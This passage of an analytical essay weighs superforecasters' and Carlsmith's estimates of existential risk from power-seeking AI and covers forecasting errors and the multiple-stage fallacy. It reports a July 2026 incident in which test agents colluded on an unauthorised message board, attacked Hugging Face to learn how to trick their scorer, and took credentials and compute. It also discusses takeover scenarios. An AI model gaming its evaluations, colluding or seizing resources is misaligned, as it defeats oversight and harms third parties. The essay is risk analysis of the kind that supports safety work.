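Even these newer forecasters have tended to expect too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

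Todd, a member of the panel, includes his own mistakes. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most people's forecasts were lower, but AI reached 94% by September. He had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a steady exponential curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and expects another two points will guess far too low.

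Many AI researchers also underestimated how fast AI would progress, though by somewhat less than superforecasters did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem like the famously hard Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

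Todd chose his examples himself, and the results of other forecasting exercises are more mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a different survey about progress in 2025 and found that most of the median forecasts were close. The FrontierMath forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

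Two of the most worried reviewers of Carlsmith's report made the opposite error, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a scenario they had published in which AI automates its own development in 2027. They estimated that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to roughly 75%. At the higher rate, the progress they predicted for one year would take 16 months. Their error is small compared with the superforecasters' error on the Olympiad, but a good forecast of AI's speed doesn't show that they are right about the danger.

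### What the events of 2026 test

Recent AI progress is most relevant to the Timelines premise, which was never the main source of the superforecasters' doubt. The tournament's superforecasters seem to have been the furthest off on timing, since the 13% chance they gave AGI by 2070 now looks much too low. But even assuming AGI, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1%.

The sceptics also got some predictions right. In the 2023 debate, they expected businesses and governments to take a long time to adopt AI, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. It is too early to know whether this will last. METR (2025) reported significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply. Some people expect AI that automates this research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effects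 would be so dramatic.

An incident in July 2026 bears on the later premises. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in separate, supposedly isolated environments. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Some joined to get credentials or shared computing infrastructure. Many tried to make their cheating look legitimate, though they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

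This incident is a real example of systems seeking access and resources to achieve a very narrow goal, a test score. The sceptics in the 2023 debate distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, so by their own standard it should count as some evidence. It also weakens the argument that developers will avoid disasters by refusing to deploy systems they can't trust, because the main model involved was internal and the attack began during a test. Carlsmith had added only a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe outside his premises, such as a system that escapes before anyone decides to deploy it.

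The July agents' actions don't settle the sceptics' stated cruxes. The best of these concerned whether models would replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The agents did acquire some resources, but Greenblatt doesn't report that they copied themselves or resisted being switched off. The question that moved sceptics most required two escalating disasters, and the attack on Hugging Face was far below that scale.

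People contained the incident, as both an optimist who trusts society to correct its mistakes and a pessimist about far more capable systems would have expected. If the optimist had given a 99% chance that people would contain agents like these, and the pessimist 95%, the outcome would favour the optimist by a factor of only 1.04. The agents were mostly trying to score well on a test, so stopping them is weak evidence about whether people could stop a system that was trying to stay in control.

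The containment was also less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July, the end of the period investigated. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so their report can't show whether they worked well or the company was lucky.

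Governments have shown some willingness to act before a disaster. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Shortly before, the median superforecaster on the panel had given a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The order didn't meet that condition because Anthropic had already released the models. The order is better evidence for the sceptics than the containment in July, because it shows a government interfering with valuable products. However, restricting who can use a system is much easier than regaining control of one.

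Superforecasters do not appear to have published a new estimate of the risk in response to the July attack. LEAP's survey on catastrophic risk closed on 10 June, about a month before the attack. When the institute published its AI models' forecasts on 11 September, it still compared them with human forecasts from May and June.

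## Whether doubt about correction is doubt about AI capability

The Good Judgment medians can be read as showing that superforecasters accept that dangerous AI is coming and will be hard to align, but trust society to correct its failures. The evidence for that trust is mostly the 5% median for Disempowerment, which forecasters could also have reached for other reasons. They may have doubted that the AI would be strong enough to win, lost track of the question's assumptions, or expected engineers to solve alignment in practice.

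### Weak AI or strong institutions

Whether a power-seeking system gains power depends on how capable it is and how strong its opponents are. Carlsmith's definition of an APS system leaves the system's capability fairly open, since it doesn't require the system to beat humans at every task that would matter in a struggle. Beating the best individual workers also doesn't mean beating the best organisations, which would have the best technology and perhaps safe AI of their own. A system trying to develop a new weapon might need laboratories, workers and time for experiments, which are hard to hide.

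Suppose Nadia and Oscar both assume that the earlier premises are true and both answer 5% for Disempowerment, for the reasons in this made-up table.

| | Nadia | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that misaligned systems far surpass the best human organisations by 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of disempowerment if they do | 81% | 9% |
| Chance of disempowerment if they don't | 1% | 1% |
| Answer for Disempowerment | 5% | 5% |

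Nadia has very little faith in institutions, but she gives a low answer because she expects the AI to be weak. Oscar thinks there is an even chance of overwhelming AI, but he trusts people to control it. To tell them apart, we would have to ask for the chance of disempowerment if the misaligned systems were far better than any human organisation at research, hacking, strategy and persuasion. Nadia would say 81% and Oscar 9%. If they learned that such systems were certain to arrive, Nadia's estimate would rise sixteenfold and Oscar's would slightly less than double.

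Good Judgment didn't ask this question, but its AGI forecasts give a partial answer. It put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 80% and of AGI at 40%, so about half of the futures with APS systems contain no AGI. If AI can take over only in the half with AGI, and the two halves are equally common among the futures that reach the Disempowerment question, the panel's 5% amounts to 10% in futures with AGI. Carlsmith's 40% is eight times the panel's 5% and would still be four times the adjusted 10%.

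So doubt about AGI explains at most about a factor of two in the eightfold gap between the superforecasters and Carlsmith on this premise. It probably explains less, because futures in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage are more likely than average to contain AGI, and some of the futures Carlsmith considers do not contain it.

The panel gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070, which also suggests that AGI alone didn't worry them much. Some may have expected a loss of control that they wouldn't call a catastrophe. But even if we apply their 40% for the Catastrophe premise here, the 6% implies a loss of control in only 15% of futures with AGI.

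None of this tests doubts about AI far beyond the human level, where the capability reading is more plausible. The sceptics in the 2023 debate expected powerful AI this century but didn't expect it to displace humans until 2450, while the concerned group expected this by 2045. McCluskey guessed that about half of the tournament's disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful it would become. These forecasters sound more like Nadia than Oscar, but they weren't the Good Judgment panel, and a late date for displacement can also reflect confidence that people will keep control.

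The same ambiguity affects the high estimates. Soares says he replaced APS systems with his own concept, AI capable enough for "accessing the Scary Stuff", such as designing nanomachines that could kill everyone. He acknowledges that some of his apparent disagreement with Carlsmith may come from this substitution. His 95% for Disempowerment therefore partly reflects systems more dangerous than those the premise describes.

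Soares expects the effects of better thinking to come in jumps. An AI that had worked out 90% of how its nanomachines would behave wouldn't get 90% of the intended effect. Carlsmith replied that aeroplanes also either fly or don't, yet the first ones flew only a few hundred feet and later ones improved gradually. He finds it harder to tell a convincing story of AI takeover without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking, but Soares thinks the AI would have such options.

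Another part of their exchange shows that capability and correction are hard to separate even in principle. Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before humans stop it by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He thought this could lead to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change attitudes, but he didn't expect one, because AI systems could pass through the narrow range of capability that allows it in a single weekend.

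Anyone who answers 5% for Disempowerment must disagree with Soares about this. They think that if AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, there is a 95% chance the systems still won't have taken over by 2070. That is a forecast about how capable the systems will be and how fast they will improve, even if they were thinking mainly about governments when they made it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

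A low product can also come from how people answer a long series of questions. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so the product of *n* steps tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it reflects the format more than the evidence.

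Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so any mistake has to be in the probabilities themselves. Soares thinks people don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true. If two or three surprising things have already happened in the predicted order, they probably have a common cause, and that cause should make the later steps more likely. His example is a Nate Silver forecast that divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. Someone who had watched Trump survive the first few stages should have become much more confident that he would survive the rest.

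Carlsmith gave an example in which several steps do justify a very low probability, a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. If the steps share a common cause, he thinks a good argument should make it a premise, for instance that Trump is a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggests very fast progress or general civilisational incompetence as possible common causes. He also told Soares that he had been thinking about revising his 40% for Disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage and a full takeover might be more closely linked than he had allowed.

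Soares also tested himself. His probabilities multiply to 77% with three steps and 69% with six, and he takes the difference as a sign that he had made the same mistake. The difference is small because he gave nearly every step at least 90%. The format distorts the estimates of people who are reluctant to give such high numbers much more.

When Soares treated survival as the outcome that requires several conditions, he listed at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Carlsmith objects that humanity might not need all three to survive. For example, a competent enough research community might solve a hard problem, or a less competent one might solve an easy problem.

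Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture a particular system, or set of systems, and forget that humanity has to stop every developer who might deploy a dangerous one.

If one takeover attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because defenders would learn from early failures, but a forecaster who pictured a single system could still be far too optimistic. Carlsmith agreed that his report could put more emphasis on the need to stop every developer. But he thought Lifland's wider proposal, to estimate the chance of reaching a good future, would bring in too many other subjects, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

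The tendency to answer 50% can't explain the superforecasters' result by itself. Their six medians multiply to 0.21%, about a seventh of the 1.6% that six answers of 50% would give. Their answers of 25% and 5% are too far below 50% to be explained by reluctance to sound certain, but could be explained by a failure to assume that the earlier premises were true.

### Multiplied and direct estimates

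Superforecasters received a survey question about this problem that the earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report hadn't. It included a warning that people might not condition properly on earlier premises, or might avoid suitably extreme probabilities. It asked whether the product of a respondent's answers differed significantly from their direct estimate of the risk, and in which direction.

The format did not always push estimates down. The product of the medians was three times the median overall estimate in the first round (0.89% against 0.3%) and about a fifth of it at the end (0.21% against 1%).

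The first-round answers allow a better test, based on multiplying each person's own premise estimates together. Eighteen of the 21 superforecasters gave a usable number for every premise and for the overall risk. The median of their products is 0.20% and the median of their overall estimates is 0.25%, so most of the first-round discrepancy disappears.

But the close match is not good evidence that they avoided the fallacy. For 13 of the 18, the overall estimate equals the product of the six answers, apart from rounding or other small differences. They probably got it by multiplying, and if so, it isn't an independent check. Of the other five, four gave an overall estimate above their product, as Soares would predict, and one gave an estimate below it. One of the four is AI Expert 10, whose published answers are averages of two sets, so that comparison is especially unreliable.

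The two largest mismatches came from AI Expert 4, whose answers multiply to 0.007% compared with a stated 5%, and AI Expert 9, whose answers multiply to 0.4% compared with a stated 15%. Their possible misreading of the Catastrophe premise explains only part of the gap, since without that premise their answers still multiply to only 0.1% and 4.1%.

They may have ignored the conditions on some of the other premises too. AI Expert 9 gave 15% for both Disempowerment and the overall risk. This expert's first four answers multiply to 27%, so if the Disempowerment answer was the chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070, with nothing assumed, the conditional probability should have been about 55%. The expert, who appeared to trust society to correct failures, would then be more pessimistic about correction than Carlsmith.

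Good Judgment published only medians for the final round, so we can't look for similar cases there, but we can estimate how much they might matter. If the direct estimate of 1% is right and the whole shortfall comes from Disempowerment, the panel should have answered 24% on that premise. Disempowerment would then account for only 31% of the remaining gap with Carlsmith, compared with 58% for High-Impact Failures. If the last three premises were all too low by the same factor, Disempowerment would be about 8% and would still contribute the most to the gap.

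Disempowerment's first place therefore depends on the fallacy not being concentrated in that question. There is some reason to think it was, because the question comes fifth and respondents must imagine a world in which a great deal has already gone wrong. But the direct estimate of 1% isn't obviously more accurate than the product, since, as Carlsmith points out, a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

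### Optimism about alignment under other premises

The superforecasters gave 58% to Alignment Difficulty, the premise that safe AI systems are harder to build than unsafe ones. A forecaster could accept this premise without being pessimistic about alignment. Engineers build safe nuclear reactors even though unsafe ones are much easier to build, and the forecaster may expect the same of AI. They could then give High-Impact Failures 10% because they expect developers to do the extra work before deploying anything. The 10% would look like confidence about deployment, although much of it would reflect confidence in alignment research.

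The same optimism can appear under Disempowerment. Aschenbrenner hoped for a pause after an accident. If it worked, society would have corrected the failure by solving the technical problem late. Carlsmith also expects alignment research to become more useful as researchers gain years of experience with capable systems. In his replies to Soares, he warns against picturing deployment as pressing one big red button with no idea what will happen. He expects developers to try systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and take back control when they see problems.

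Doubts about institutions can also fall under the Alignment Difficulty premise. For Soares, alignment is too difficult if it takes longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first careless deployment. He imagines a laboratory that catches its AI planning to kill all humans and retrains it until the plans no longer show up in tests. He also imagines a team that releases an unsafe system because a government is already using a copy recklessly. Carlsmith disagrees with him about how people would behave. He expects a much stronger reaction from a laboratory head who saw explicit plans to kill everyone, but he is less sure about subtler signs.

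One reply is to count all of High-Impact Failures, the fourth premise, as technical. The technical share of the gap with Carlsmith then rises from −18% to 12%, still far below the 65% for Disempowerment, the fifth premise. This accounts for technical optimism in the fourth premise, but any in the fifth remains uncounted because nobody knows how much of the 5% depends on a late technical solution.

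It would help to also ask forecasters how likely disempowerment is if nobody ever learns to align such systems. Those who rely on security, regulation and military force would still give a low answer, while those who rely on engineers to find a solution in time would raise their estimates a lot.

### Conclusions that hold despite the objections

We can avoid drawing these borders by treating Alignment Difficulty, High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment as one step. If APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, the superforecasters' medians imply a 0.7% chance that misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070, and Carlsmith's numbers imply 10.4%. This step accounts for 83% of the gap between the products of their six premise probabilities. If we instead use the superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% and adjust only this step to match it, the step still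 accounts for 67%.

The superforecasters' low estimate therefore came mainly from doubt about what would happen between the arrival of APS systems and a permanent loss of human power. Their medians implied a 72% chance that people could build these systems and would want to, and a reluctance to give high probabilities would only have made that figure too low.

The claim that the superforecasters trusted society to correct failures is much less certain. Some may have, but others may have expected weak AI or a technical solution, and the medians don't show how many held each view. The 58% for Alignment Difficulty also doesn't show that they expected alignment to fail. They could have thought that alignment would be hard but that developers would achieve it anyway.
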